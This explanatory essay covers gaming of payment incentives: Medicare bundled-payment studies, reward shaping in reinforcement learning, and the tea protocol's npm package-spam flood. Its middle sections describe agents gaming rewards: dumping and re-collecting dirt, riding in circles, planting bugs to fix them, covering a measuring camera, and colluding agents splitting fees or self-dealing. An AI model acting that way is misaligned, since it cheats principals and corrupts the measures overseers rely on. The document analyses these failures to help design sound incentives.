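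After the draw, CMS dropped 8 of the 75 areas because too many of their hospitals already belonged to another bundled payment program, but it didn't remove the equivalent areas from the comparison group. *Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment Program for Lower Extremity Joint Replacement* (Finkelstein, Ji and colleagues, 2018) therefore keeps all 75 in the analysis and uses the original draw to estimate the effect. Selection raised an area's chance of taking part by about 89 percentage points, so the effect of taking part is roughly the difference between the two original groups divided by 0.89.

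The results cover 131,285 operations from the first year. The main question was how many patients went from the hospital to an institution, such as a nursing or rehabilitation facility, instead of home.

| First-year measure | Comparison areas | Difference under CJR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients discharged to an institution | 33.7% | −2.9 points | −4.95 to −0.90 |
| Spending on institutional care per episode | $3,871 | −$307 | −$587 to −$27 |
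| Total spending per episode | $22,872 | −$453 | −$909 to +$3 |
| Total spending including bonuses | $22,872 | +$234 | −$214 to +$683 |

Hospitals sent fewer patients to institutions, and Medicare spent less on that care. The fall in total spending was not quite statistically significant, and after counting the bonuses, Finkelstein and colleagues found no sign that Medicare had saved money. They also found no significant change in complications, readmissions or emergency visits.

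The effect grew as the program continued. From July 2016 to September 2017, before bonuses and penalties, payments to hospitals and other facilities fell by $812 (3.1%) more per episode in the 75 selected areas than in the comparison areas. Patients who went to an institution also left 1.7 days sooner. Complications followed the same trend in both groups.

These results suggest that some of the care provided under payment by the piece was unnecessary. Almost all the savings came from care after the hospital stay, where doctors often disagree about how much a patient needs. Payments for the stay itself hardly changed. Medicare already paid a fixed price for each type of case, and Joynt Maddox points out that hospitals had no reason to cut their own revenue.

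### Volunteers and later years

Finkelstein and colleagues cite earlier studies that found larger savings: a 4% fall in spending under a voluntary program for joint replacements, and a 21% fall in one health system that took part in it. CJR's first-year incentives were about a quarter as large as the voluntary program's, which explains part of the gap. Hospitals that volunteer also differ from other hospitals. A hospital that already spends less than the target can sign up and collect a bonus without changing anything, and one that spends more can stay away.

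In a later voluntary program, hospitals cut spending by an average of $324 per episode, but Medicare lost $171 million over four years because it paid more in bonuses than it saved, according to research reported in TechTarget's *New study supports mandatory bundled payment models*. Medicare came out ahead only in the fourth year, after CMS stopped letting hospitals choose individual conditions to participate in and began adjusting targets retrospectively.

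The lottery lasted less than two years in its full form, because in 2018 CMS let hospitals in 33 of the 67 areas choose whether to stay. According to Becker's Hospital Review, CJR lost money for Medicare over its first five years, largely because of voluntary participants who have since left.

The last three years went better. TechTarget's *CJR Model's $180M savings pave way for nationwide expansion* summarizes the final official evaluation, which covers October 2021 to December 2024 and estimates that Medicare saved a net $180 million. More than three-quarters came from lower spending, and the rest from hospitals that exceeded their spending targets and had to repay money. Spending fell by $1,226 per planned operation but only about $110 per fracture, perhaps because patients can't arrange home care before an unexpected injury. The four quality measures based on claims didn't change. The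 $180 million estimate is uncertain because the drop in total payments was not statistically significant, even at the 10% level.

### What a larger unit leaves open

Let P be the price of an episode, and let cᵢ be what episode i costs the hospital. If P were the hospital's only income, its profit from n episodes would be

(P − c₁) + (P − c₂) + … + (P − cₙ).

A needless service inside an episode adds cost but no revenue, so providers no longer profit from splitting an episode into more services. But an extra episode adds P − c to profit, just as an extra piece adds p − c under a fee per piece, so the incentive is now to multiply episodes. A patient with two bad knees might have both replaced in one stay, which makes one episode, or in two stays four months apart, which makes two. There can be good medical reasons for either choice, and Medicare can't easily tell why a provider chose one over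 the other.

Inventing an episode brings in much more money than inventing a service, but it also takes much more effort, because a hospital needs a willing patient and a surgeon and has to perform a major operation. Finkelstein and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in eligible operations under CJR. Comparison areas had 7.2 per 1,000 Medicare enrollees, and CJR areas had 0.05 more, with a confidence interval from 0.32 fewer to 0.42 more. That rules out a rise of more than about 6%. But CJR gave hospitals only a weak incentive to add operations, because an extra operation earned the usual fees in both groups and CJR added at most a 5% bonus. A software agent that can open new tasks with almost no effort would have a much stronger incentive.

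The formula also rewards a hospital for choosing patients whose care costs less than P. CJR's targets accounted for hip fractures and the type of admission, but not for age or most other illnesses, so a frail patient was likely to cost more than the target allowed. Hospitals don't seem to have turned many such patients away. Average illness scores didn't change in the first year, and the share of patients in the costliest quarter by predicted spending didn't change in the first 18 months. The share who had first joined Medicare because of a disability did fall, by 0.6 percentage points. Adjusting for such differences barely changes the estimated savings.

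A target that ignores how hard the cases are can also penalize hospitals that do nothing wrong. *Association of the Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment With Joint Replacement Outcomes* (Kim, Meath and colleagues, 2019) compared hospitals that had many patients poor enough to qualify for Medicaid as well as Medicare with hospitals that had few. Both groups cut spending by similar amounts, but the hospitals with more poor patients needed deeper cuts to earn a bonus and received one less often. Becker's Hospital Review describes a University of Florida hospital that reported cutting readmissions from 17.7% to 5.1% and saving Medicare an estimated $16.4 million over five years. The hospital still ended with a penalty of more than $300,000. Its researchers blamed changes to the targets and the loss of healthier patients, whose operations had moved to outpatient settings and no longer counted.

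The remaining way to raise profit is to skimp on an episode by leaving out care the patient needs. The 90-day window limits this, since a hospital that sends someone home too early may have to pay for the readmission. The steady rates of complications and readmissions are good evidence against serious harm. Kim, Meath and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Medicare Mandatory Bundled Payment System for Hip and Knee*, even found fewer readmissions among Black patients under CJR. But claims data don't record whether a patient is in pain or can climb stairs, or how much nursing a spouse now does at home. Care delayed past day 90 is also left out of the calculation, and Medicare pays for it separately.

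### The mandatory model that began in 2026

The Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM) started on January 1, 2026, and will run for five years. About 741 hospitals in 188 areas are taking part, and participation is mandatory for nearly all of them. CMS's *Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM) Model Overview* (2025) lists five kinds of surgery: joint replacement, repair of hip and thigh fractures, spinal fusion, heart bypass and major bowel surgery. A fusion billed under any of the three spine codes in the earlier example can now start an episode, even if the patient doesn't stay overnight. Splitting that operation into two codes would raise the spending that CMS counts against the hospital.

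TEAM does more than CJR did to discourage hospitals from selecting easy patients. It adjusts target prices for factors including age, social disadvantage and hospital size, and caps the cost counted for extreme cases so that one very expensive recovery can't sharply raise a hospital's average. CMS also builds in a saving for itself by setting targets 1.5% or 2% below the spending it would otherwise expect.

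TEAM's protection against skimping is less convincing. An episode ends 30 days after discharge instead of 90, so Medicare pays separately for a problem that appears in the sixth week. TEAM collects patients' own reports of their recovery after hip and knee replacements, which cover some of what doesn't appear in claims. But a poor quality score reduces a bonus by at most 10%, so a hospital that earned a $1,000 bonus entirely by skimping would keep at least $900, as long as the harm didn't lead to expensive care within the 30 days. Like CJR, TEAM also sets a price for each operation without limiting the number of operations.

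TEAM has no results yet, because its first year runs until the end of December 2026. During that year, every hospital can choose a version with bonuses and no penalties, so the stronger incentives come later. *Simulating the Impact of the Transforming Episode Accountability Model* (Zhou, Buxbaum and Ryan, 2026) estimates that TEAM will save Medicare $2.6 million in 2026 and $46.6 million in 2030, a negligible share of what Medicare spends on hospitals. The estimate assumes that hospitals will cut spending by $500 per episode, which the evaluation will have to test. CMS is already planning a nationwide successor to CJR, which TechTarget expects to include more than 2,500 hospitals from 2028.

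## Agents that make the problem they are rewarded for solving

A cleaning robot rewarded for each unit of dirt it collects can make more work for itself by emptying its bin onto the floor, whereas a hospital needs a patient and an operating room to invent an episode of care. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, suggest judging such a robot by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warn in a footnote that a clever agent would carry dirt in every morning, clean it up quickly and score well. In a later edition of the chapter, the robot cleans up the dirt, dumps it back on the floor and cleans it up again.

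This is manufacturing, and inspecting each collection won't reveal it, because the robot really did pick up the dirt each time. Someone would have to look at the floor between collections, or notice that the robot has collected more dirt than a small office should produce.

The later edition recommends rewarding a clean floor, for example with one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps minus a penalty for electricity use and noise. An agent that dumps dirt then earns fewer points for as long as the dirt lies there. Russell and Norvig explain in their footnote that a designer might still choose the worse measure because weighing the dirt in the bin is easier than finding out how clean the floor is. Principals who count completed pieces often do so for the same reason.

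### A bicycle learner that rode in circles

The robot is a thought experiment, but three years after the footnote, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) reported a real case in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. A beginner almost never reaches a distant goal by accident, so they added smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping.

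Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's account of their first experiments, in which they rewarded a program for driving a bicycle toward a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle ended up circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 meters.

On each lap, the bicycle approached the goal for part of the way and moved away from it for the rest. Moving away carried no penalty, so the bicycle could keep creating distance and then earn rewards for covering it. If a circle has radius r and the goal lies outside it, the nearest and farthest points on the circle differ by 2r in their distance from the goal, so each lap includes 2r meters of approach. If every meter of approach earned the same reward, a lap with a radius of 20 meters earned as much as riding 40 meters straight toward the goal, and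 a lap with a radius of 50 meters earned as much as riding 100.

Klassen gives a simpler version with a bicycle that moves along a row of positions. Reaching the goal earns 100 points and ends the attempt, and each earlier move loses 1 point. If the designer adds a 3-point bonus for each move toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1. Together the two steps earn 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat them without limit, eventually earning more than it would by going to the goal.

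### Rewarding the change in a measure

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards a designer can safely add. Their rule uses a state, which describes the whole situation at one moment, such as where the robot is and how much dirt is on the floor. A potential function, Φ, gives each state a number, usually higher for better states. The discount factor, γ, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 10 on the next step counts as 9.9 now.

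When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, this is just the change in the potential. A move that raises the potential earns a reward, and undoing it takes the same amount away. In Klassen's example, the four positions before the goal get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Moving forward still adds 3 points, but moving back now subtracts 3. One step forward and one step back gives 2 − 4 = −2 points in total, the same as before the designer added a bonus.

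The proof adds up the extra rewards over a whole sequence of states. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, set it out for an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Discounted to the start, its extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because everything between the two ends cancels. After N steps, the total is

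γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the sequence goes on forever and the potential stays within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero and leaves −Φ(s₀). That amount depends only on where the agent started, so the extra rewards add the same total to every course of action and don't change which one is best. Klassen notes that nearly optimal behavior also stays nearly optimal, because the extra rewards lower the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s).

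An agent that leaves state s and returns to it after N steps earns γᴺΦ(s) − Φ(s). This is zero if there is no discounting or if Φ(s) is zero. Otherwise, it equals what the agent would have earned by staying in s for N steps, so the agent gains nothing by looping.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the original reward, except rescaling it, can make a worse course of action look best unless the designer knows more about the task.

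### The cleaning robot again

Let the potential Φ be minus the number of units of dirt on the floor, and let γ be 0.99. A clean floor has a potential of 0, and a floor with 10 units of dirt has a potential of −10. If the robot dumps 10 units on a clean floor, it receives 0.99 × (−10) − 0 = −9.9. When it collects them on the next step, it receives 0.99 × 0 − (−10) = 10, which is 9.9 when discounted to the time of dumping, so the robot gains nothing overall.

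A reward of 1 for each unit collected gives a different result because dumping carries no penalty. The table shows the total reward under each rule, discounted to the start.

| What the robot does on a clean floor | 1 per unit collected | F, the change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Dumps 10 units and collects them on the next step | 9.9 | 0 |
| Repeats this forever | 497.5 | 0 |
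| Dumps 10 units and leaves them there | 0 | 0 |

The robot in the last row makes a mess and leaves it, so it loses 9.9 at first. Each later step with 10 units on the floor earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1, and over an endless future these rewards add up to 9.9 after discounting, which cancels the loss. With F as its only reward, then, the robot has no long-run reason to clean the floor or to keep it clean.

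Ng and colleagues' rule applies to rewards added to a main reward, and the main reward has to express what the principal wants. If the main reward is one point per clean square at each step, dumping dirt loses points, and adding F doesn't change that. But if the main reward is still 1 per unit collected, the robot keeps earning 9.9 from each round of dumping and collecting even with F added, so the principal has to stop rewarding it by the unit.

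The change in potential can serve as the whole payment if the job has a fixed end. Without discounting, the rewards over a shift add up to the dirt at the start minus the dirt at the end, so the principal in effect pays for the result in installments. A robot that takes the floor from 10 units to 2 earns 8, however often it dumped and collected dirt in between. This goes beyond the theorem, because the principal wants the extra rewards to influence how the task ends. In the undiscounted case, the theorem excludes that influence by requiring a potential of zero in the state that ends the task.

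Payment for a shift also depends on when the principal first measures the floor. The robot in Russell and Norvig's footnote brings in dirt each morning. If it does so before the first measurement, it earns 10 for removing dirt that it brought in, so the principal has to measure the floor before the robot can change it.

### Paying for stages without paying for repeats

Potentials can still give the early feedback that makes payment by the piece attractive. Ng and colleagues describe how to build them from the distance to the goal or from subgoals, which are stages on the way. One of the experiments that Klassen presents uses a grid on which the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal. The potential is

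Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5,

where n is the number of stages completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises to −28, −20, −12 and −4 as the agent picks up the flags. Without discounting, each flag earns 8. If the agent could put a flag back, it would lose 8 and earn 8 again for picking it up.

This also removes the gain from splitting. Suppose the agent gets from state a to state c by way of b. Without discounting, the two moves earn

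[Φ(b) − Φ(a)] + [Φ(c) − Φ(b)] = Φ(c) − Φ(a),

the same as a single move from a to c. The rule is additive, like payment in proportion to size. Work outside the assigned task earns nothing at all, so a potential that measured progress on the assigned problem would have given no reward for the unrelated problems that Rahman and colleagues' models added to their answers.

Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the true long-run value of each state, because each step's reward would then immediately show whether the step was a mistake. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Devlin and Kudenko extend an earlier proof to show that adding F to the reward has the same effect as giving a simple learner Φ as its first guess about how good each state is. For an agent that learns alone, a bad guess slows learning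 but doesn't change the best behavior.

Choosing what the potential counts is harder when the agent can create new sub-tasks. Suppose an agent repairs software, the job has a fixed end, and there is no discounting. If Φ is the number of bug reports the agent has closed, the agent earns 1 by planting a bug, reporting it and fixing it. If Φ is minus the number of open reports, filing a report loses the agent 1 and closing it earns 1, so planted bugs earn nothing. But finding and fixing a real bug that nobody knew about also earns nothing. Φ would have to be minus the number of all bugs, known and unknown, so that fixing a real bug earns 1 and planting and fixing one earns 0. The principal can't count bugs that nobody has found, so it would need an independent estimate of the software's quality, such as hidden tests.

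### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem takes the potential as given, so it doesn't protect against an agent that tampers with how the potential is measured. Suppose the principal measures dirt with a camera, and the floor has 10 units of dirt at the start of a shift. If the robot covers the lens, the measured potential rises from −10 to 0 and the robot earns 10, as much as it would for cleaning the floor. It would lose 10 by uncovering the lens, so it has reason to leave it covered. If the main reward also relies on the camera, covering the lens may be the best policy from the start, and adding F won't change that. *Intelligent Agents* warns of a similar problem with measuring success by an agent's opinion of its own performance, since the agent could get a perfect score by deluding itself.

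The potential also doesn't count any damage that the designer left out of it. A robot that strips the varnish off the floor to remove a stain earns the full reward for removing the stain. Pointless dumping and collecting doesn't lower the robot's total reward under F, although it wastes the principal's electricity. With a penalty of 0.1 for each step with the motor running, the robot would lose about 0.2 per round. But a principal can penalize only the kinds of damage it has thought of and can measure.

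The proof also requires F to use the same discount factor as the agent. If F uses 0.9 while the robot discounts at 0.99, the robot loses only 9 by dumping 10 units and gains 9.9 by collecting them on the next step. It does even better by leaving the dirt where it is. Each step with a dirty floor then earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, which adds up to 99 after discounting over an endless future, far more than the penalty of 9 for making the mess. A mismatch in the other direction is less dangerous. If F uses a factor of 1, the robot loses 10 by dumping and gains 9.9 by collecting, so it loses a little each time. In training, designers choose both factors and can make them match, but a principal that hires an outside agent may not know how much that agent discounts the future.

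Finally, the potential of each state has to stay the same over time. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) names this assumption as a limitation of the existing proofs. Suppose the robot dumps 10 units of dirt and receives −9.9, and the principal then decides that dirt matters twice as much. The dirty floor's potential drops from −10 to −20, so collecting the dirt earns 20, or 19.8 after discounting, and the robot gains a net 9.9 from a mess it made itself. The principal can prevent this by also counting the drop in potential against the robot.

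### When one agent makes the mess and another cleans it

A robot that can't gain reward by making a mess itself might still gain from a mess another robot makes. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to several agents that learn in the same environment, each with its own reward. There may be no single best course of action in this setting, so Devlin and Kudenko consider Nash equilibria, which are combinations of behavior in which no agent can gain by changing only its own part. Each agent's extra rewards still telescope to −Φ(s₀), whatever the other agents do, so adding F to the rewards of one agent or all of them neither removes nor creates Nash equilibria.

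But Devlin and Kudenko used a small two-agent game to show that the extra rewards can change which equilibrium the agents reach. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe result worth 9 or to a state in which both agents must choose the same action. They get 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. Devlin and Kudenko ran each version 100 times, with 100,000 rounds per run.

| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
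|---|---|
| None | The best result, 72% of the time |
| Potential that favors matching | The best result, 100% of the time |
| Potential that favors mismatching | The safe result |
| Fixed bonuses for entering certain states, with the largest for a mismatch | To mismatch |

In the last version, the agents earned a bonus of 30 for each mismatch, which more than made up for the loss of 10. They learned to fail on purpose, much as the bicycle agent learned to ride away from its goal. The potential that favored mismatching pushed the agents toward the same failure, but mismatching was still not an equilibrium, so they never settled on it and ended up with 9 points instead of 10. The game is tiny, and its agents were simple learners that kept a table of values, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. The proof applies to games of any size, but it doesn't show which equilibrium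 a training method will find.

In the cleaning example, suppose robot A dumps 10 units on a clean floor and robot B collects them on the next step. The pair's gain depends on whose reward includes F and which changes count. All amounts are discounted to the moment of dumping.

| Who receives F | When A dumps | When B collects | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, for every change to the floor | B: −9.9 | B: +9.9 | 0 |
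| A and B, each for its own changes | A: −9.9 | B: +9.9 | 0 |
| B, only for its own changes | 0 | B: +9.9 | +9.9 |

The first row follows the theorem, in which F depends only on the state and not on who changed it. B loses 9.9 as soon as A makes the mess, and cleaning up only recovers that loss. Even if the two robots plan this together, they gain nothing to share, because the sum telescopes for any sequence of states, however it came about.

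The contract in the third row is probably the most natural one to write. It pays the cleaner for cleaning and ignores dirt that other people bring in. But it charges nobody for the mess, and the pair gains 9.9 if B can pay A a share. The same thing happens if the principal hires B only after A has dirtied the floor, because the first measurement then comes too late.

Both safe arrangements have drawbacks. Under the first, B loses 9.9 whenever a stranger walks in with muddy shoes, and gets it back only by cleaning up. A training process can impose this on a model, but a human contractor would ask for a higher fee or turn the job down. The second arrangement is fairer, but it works only if the principal knows who caused each change and everyone who can make a mess is under the same rule. The principal may be able to tell from an orchestrator's log which sub-agent edited which file, but it's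 harder to tell who caused a fault that appears only when two pieces are combined.

Adding F preserves every equilibrium, including the bad ones. Suppose B already earns a fee for each unit it collects and passes part of that fee on to A. A then gains by making messes and B gains by cleaning them up, and adding F to both of their rewards gives neither a reason to stop.

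## Token rewards for counted work: junk packages and self-dealing accounts

The two robots that shared a cleaning fee had to cooperate, but online one person can play both parts by opening a second account. The temptation to do this is strongest where accounts are free and a formula determines who gets paid. The tea protocol, a well-documented case, promised cryptocurrency tokens to people who write open-source software and set each person's share by counting links between software packages. People responded by publishing well over 100,000 packages that nobody needed.

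They did this with simple scripts, not autonomous AI agents. Markets where AI agents hire and pay each other are open to the same trick. It is easy to work out when cheating is profitable in these markets, but hard to find out how often it happens.

### How tea scored a package

Programmers publish reusable code as packages in online registries. The largest registry that tea supported is npm, which holds more than three million JavaScript packages. If package A needs package B, A lists B as a dependency, and A is called a dependent of B.

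Max Howell created Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software, and made no money from it. He founded tea with Timothy Lewis to pay the people behind such projects. According to *What happened to tea* (2026), the protocol gives each package a score called teaRank, modeled on PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links that point to them. The exact formula is secret, but *Spilling the Tea* (Wyss, De Carli and Davidson, 2025) explains that the score depends mostly on how many other packages rely on a package, directly or through a chain, and that the protocol distributes tokens daily in proportion to the score.

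Dependencies between packages therefore raised the score. Real dependents are a reasonable sign of value, because a programmer who relies on a package has presumably found it useful. But a dependency is just a line in a text file, and registering a package name is free. Anyone could publish one package, add a thousand empty ones that listed it as a dependency, and climb the ranking.

The protocol's designers expected this and built in two defenses, which Wyss and colleagues describe from tea's documentation. The first is a parameter, κ, that limits how much influence a package can pass on to its dependencies and divides that amount evenly among them. The second tracks changes in the number and depth of a package's dependents over a set period. This second defense might catch a sudden flood of junk packages, but a spammer could publish them slowly enough to imitate natural growth.

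A simplified version of the score, with invented numbers, shows the limits of the first defense. Suppose each new package starts with 1 unit of influence and passes on 0.85 units, and a spammer publishes 1,000 junk packages. If they all list a single package registered for rewards, that package ends up with 1 + 850 = 851 units. If they all list the same ten registered packages, each receives 85 units and ends up with 86, or 860 in total. Listing more packages adds almost no influence, which is what κ is meant to ensure. But 10,000 junk packages would pass on ten times as much influence as 1,000.

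The score is also logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in influence adds the same amount. This weakens the reward for piling dependents onto one package, but it makes splitting more attractive. On a base-10 scale, the package with 851 units scores 2.9, while the ten packages with 86 units score about 1.9 each, or 19.3 together. The spammer would earn more than six times as much by spreading the same junk over ten registered packages. Paying by the square root of size also rewards splitting.

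### The flood

In February 2024, tea opened a trial version of its network, where participants earned points that would convert to tokens at launch. The security company Phylum, now part of Veracode, was monitoring npm at the time. Veracode's *The Great npm Garbage Patch* reports that npm received about 1,500 packages each business day at the start of the year and more than 48,000 on April 8.

That month, Sonatype's *Devs flood npm with 10000 packages to reward themselves with tea tokens* reported about 15,000 packages from two developers, one of whom had published 13,995 through several accounts. The packages contained small amounts of code copied from legitimate projects, and each depended on several others by the same person. The developer told Sonatype that they had wanted to popularize a package and see whether many dependencies would raise its ranking in search engines.

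Other people tried to claim work they hadn't done by proposing changes to strangers' projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that would have added their own payment details. Howell called these proposals "disgusting and counter productive". The spam came back after the first wave. Gooding (2024), in *Massive Automated Spam Campaign Abuses GitHub to Flood npm Registry*, reported thousands of new junk packages in one week in July.

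Estimates of the total differ widely. Phylum sampled 900 of the 890,000 packages that had appeared on npm since February 2024. Heise's *Open Source* reports that about 70% of the sample was spam, which would mean roughly 620,000 junk packages. Heise also found a package with more than 99,000 dependents, most of which had random-looking names. One package in this network, random-job-selector, depended on random-drink-selector and random-religion-selector.

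Wyss and colleagues arrived at a much lower figure by searching an archive of nearly 3.9 million npm packages, as it stood in March 2025. They found 50,953 packages with the file that registers a package for tea rewards, and another 484,595 that depended on those packages directly or indirectly. They classed a package as likely spam if it met three conditions:

- Its author first published it in 2024 or later.
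- It had no more than 350 downloads a week, which npm's maintainers consider the most that bots alone would produce.
- It either contained the registration file or depended on other likely spam.

This filter caught 207,101 packages, including 98.6% of those registered for rewards. Wyss and colleagues rightly call the total an upper estimate, because a beginner who honestly registered a small new package in 2024 would meet all three conditions. Still, the filter seems to have caught mostly spam. When the researchers removed the flagged packages, the spike in publications in early 2024 almost disappeared. Only 2.7% of the flagged packages had a unique arrangement of files, compared with 73.6% of the others.

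The gap between 207,101 and 620,000 is far too large to be sampling error. Different definitions may explain some of it, since Wyss and colleagues counted only packages with some connection to a registered one. Their figure is the better estimate of the spam that could have affected tea's rewards, because they traced every connection instead of extrapolating from a sample of 900 packages.

They also found about three supporting packages for every registered package among the likely spam. That ratio fits the incentive to spread junk over many registered packages, but spammers may simply have added the registration file to everything they published.

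### Scripts that publish themselves, with some help

The registration file, tea.yaml, is a few lines long. A sample in Veracode's *Digital Detritus* contains a version number, a cryptocurrency wallet address under the heading "codeOwners", and the number of owners who have to approve decisions. The protocol sends tokens to that address, so a spammer has to name a wallet to collect a reward, which makes spam easier to find. The supporting packages don't need the file, but their dependencies lead back to a package that has it.

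Amazon's security researchers used both clues. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes how they deployed a new detection rule on October 24, 2025, and combined it with AI-based methods. They looked for tea.yaml files, minimal or copied code, predictable names, and packages that depended on each other in circles. They had flagged thousands by November 7 and more than 150,000 by November 12. They reported the packages to the Open Source Security Foundation, which gave each one an identifier within 30 minutes on average so that other security tools could block it.

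Amazon found these packages within three weeks, but spammers had probably published many of them much earlier. Wyss and colleagues found that 93.8% of the packages they identified as likely spam were still on npm. *What happened to tea* cites an analysis by the security company Endor Labs that traced part of the same campaign back nearly two years.

Many of the packages contained a copy of the script that had published them. According to OpenSourceMalware, the script changed the package's description file so that npm would accept it as public, gave the package a new name and a random version number, published it, and started again. In the latest campaign, the names often included Indonesian words for food. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the script published a package every 7 to 10 seconds, or 17,000 a day. That interval gives between 8,600 and 12,300 a day, but even at the slower rate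 a single copy of the script could have published 150,000 packages in under three weeks.

*Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm* (Burckhardt, 2025) shows that the script did not spread by itself. Installing the package did not run the script, and a person had to start it by hand. If installation had triggered it, it would have crashed because a file it needed was missing. AWS is therefore wrong to call this a self-replicating attack, as are the news reports that called it a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself). Burckhardt traces the packages to about a dozen accounts created for the purpose.

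So people decided to farm the tokens, and software did only the repetitive part. An AI agent with a similar reward and permission to publish would need no more skill than that software to do the same. Lewis drew a similar lesson in a January 2026 statement on the risks facing open-source software (tea.xyz, 2026): "At scale, automation alone is enough." The statement cites the 150,000 packages as an abuse of "crypto-based incentive systems", and the system they abused was tea's own.

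### What the protocol and the registries changed

DevClass' *Npm overflowing with Tea spam* notes that tea announced a verification process in February 2024, but the spam continued. In November 2025, after Amazon's report, tea stopped distributing rewards for the affected period and promised new rules against spam. Howell said the protocol would slash the farmers' rewards.

It also began checking identities. In a press release, tea said that users of one trial network created more than 11 million wallets in eight weeks, while 177,000 addresses passed an identity check, a ratio of about 62 to 1. Some of the unchecked wallets may have belonged to real people who didn't bother with the check, but one person can create any number of wallets, so the wallet count is a poor measure of how many people took part.

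Blockworks' *Tea Protocol*, a disclosure from May 2026, describes how the project plans to pay out tokens. Software maintainers are to receive 15% of all tokens, partly according to teaRank. They have to prove their identity with the cryptographic keys that many developers already use to sign their work, which makes it harder to claim somebody else's project. Another 8% will reward activity after launch, including registering packages, so tea still plans to pay for something that a script can do.

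The registries had no control over the reward formula and had to deal with the spam after it arrived. RubyGems, the registry for the language Ruby, tightened its publishing limits and blocked the accounts responsible. In April 2024, GitHub took down packages from the second of the two developers Sonatype described. But npm had removed only around 6% of the likely spam about a year after the first wave, according to figures from Wyss and colleagues. The packages Amazon had identified were gone by mid-November 2025, according to Burckhardt.

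In the medical and training examples, the principal paid for the needless pieces. Here much of the burden fell on others who had not agreed to take part. Registries stored the junk, security companies had to scan it, and programmers had to search through it.

### Whether the spammers earned anything

There is no verified case of a spammer receiving tokens and selling them. The developer behind the 13,995 packages told Sonatype that the experiment had earned no rewards. Infosecurity Magazine's *“IndonesianFoods” npm Worm Publishes 44,000 Malicious Packages* reports that Endor Labs found a spammer boasting of token earnings in a junk package's description, but nobody seems to have matched that claim to a payment.

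The timing also makes large earnings unlikely. The token didn't begin trading until June 2026, so any earlier rewards were points or trial tokens without an official market. In May, tea's disclosure still described the main distribution as planned but not carried out. *What happened to tea* found the distribution still unsettled a week after trading began, when some trial participants were complaining that the system listed them as ineligible even though they had passed the identity check. The article says that honest maintainers are left holding the same token as the farmers, but it doesn't document a payout to any farmer.

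The prospect of payment was apparently enough to attract junk packages. A week after launch the token was worth about $0.00007, 86% less than buyers had paid in a public sale the previous September. At that price, the 15 billion tokens set aside for maintainers were worth about $1 million. If the likely spam had captured a tenth of this, each of the roughly 50,000 registered junk packages would have earned about $2. Even with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being paid, a package would have been worth 2 cents to its publisher, for a few seconds of computer time.

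### When it pays to hire yourself

Some online markets let AI agents post jobs, accept them and pay each other. The operator of a new market may add a bonus for each completed job, because neither buyers nor sellers will come without the other. An owner who controls two agents can then collect the bonus by having one hire the other.

Let p be the price of the job and f the fee rate that the operator charges on it. The bonus is b, and c covers every other cost, such as transaction charges and the effort of producing something that looks like finished work. The buyer's account pays p, and the seller's account receives p − fp. Since both accounts belong to the same owner, the price cancels out, and the profit is

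b − fp − c.

Self-dealing pays whenever b is greater than fp + c. With a fixed bonus, a higher price only raises the fee, so the owner earns the most by posting many jobs at the lowest price the market allows.

The operator might instead pay a bonus in proportion to the price. If the bonus rate is β, the profit becomes

(β − f)p − c,

which is positive when β is greater than f + c/p. In words, the bonus rate has to exceed the fee rate plus the other costs as a share of the price. The owner now prefers large jobs, because the other costs matter less as the price rises. The table shows both rules, with an invented fee rate of 5% and other costs of 2 cents per job.

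| Price of the job | Profit with a $1 bonus | Profit with a 6% bonus | Profit with a 5% bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.975 | −$0.019 | −$0.02 |
| $2 | $0.88 | $0 | −$0.02 |
| $10 | $0.48 | $0.08 | −$0.02 |
| $100 | −$4.02 | $0.98 | −$0.02 |

The owner gets the price back after each job, minus the fee, so little more than ten cents can pay for one ten-cent job after another. Under the fixed bonus, the owner earns $975 from a thousand of them. The operator could remove the profit by requiring a minimum price, but with these numbers it would have to be $19.60, which would shut out every honest job cheaper than that.

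A proportional bonus is safe if its rate is no higher than the fee rate, as in the last column. It then works as a discount on the fee. The operator can use it to make honest trade free, but a higher rate would subsidize self-dealing as well as honest trade.

### Sharing a fixed pool

Token projects often set aside a fixed amount and divide it among participants, as tea planned to do. Suppose that a market divides a pool of B dollars in proportion to each trader's volume. Honest traders have a volume of W, and a self-dealer adds a fake volume of V. Leaving out other costs, the self-dealer's profit is

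B × V/(V + W) − fV.

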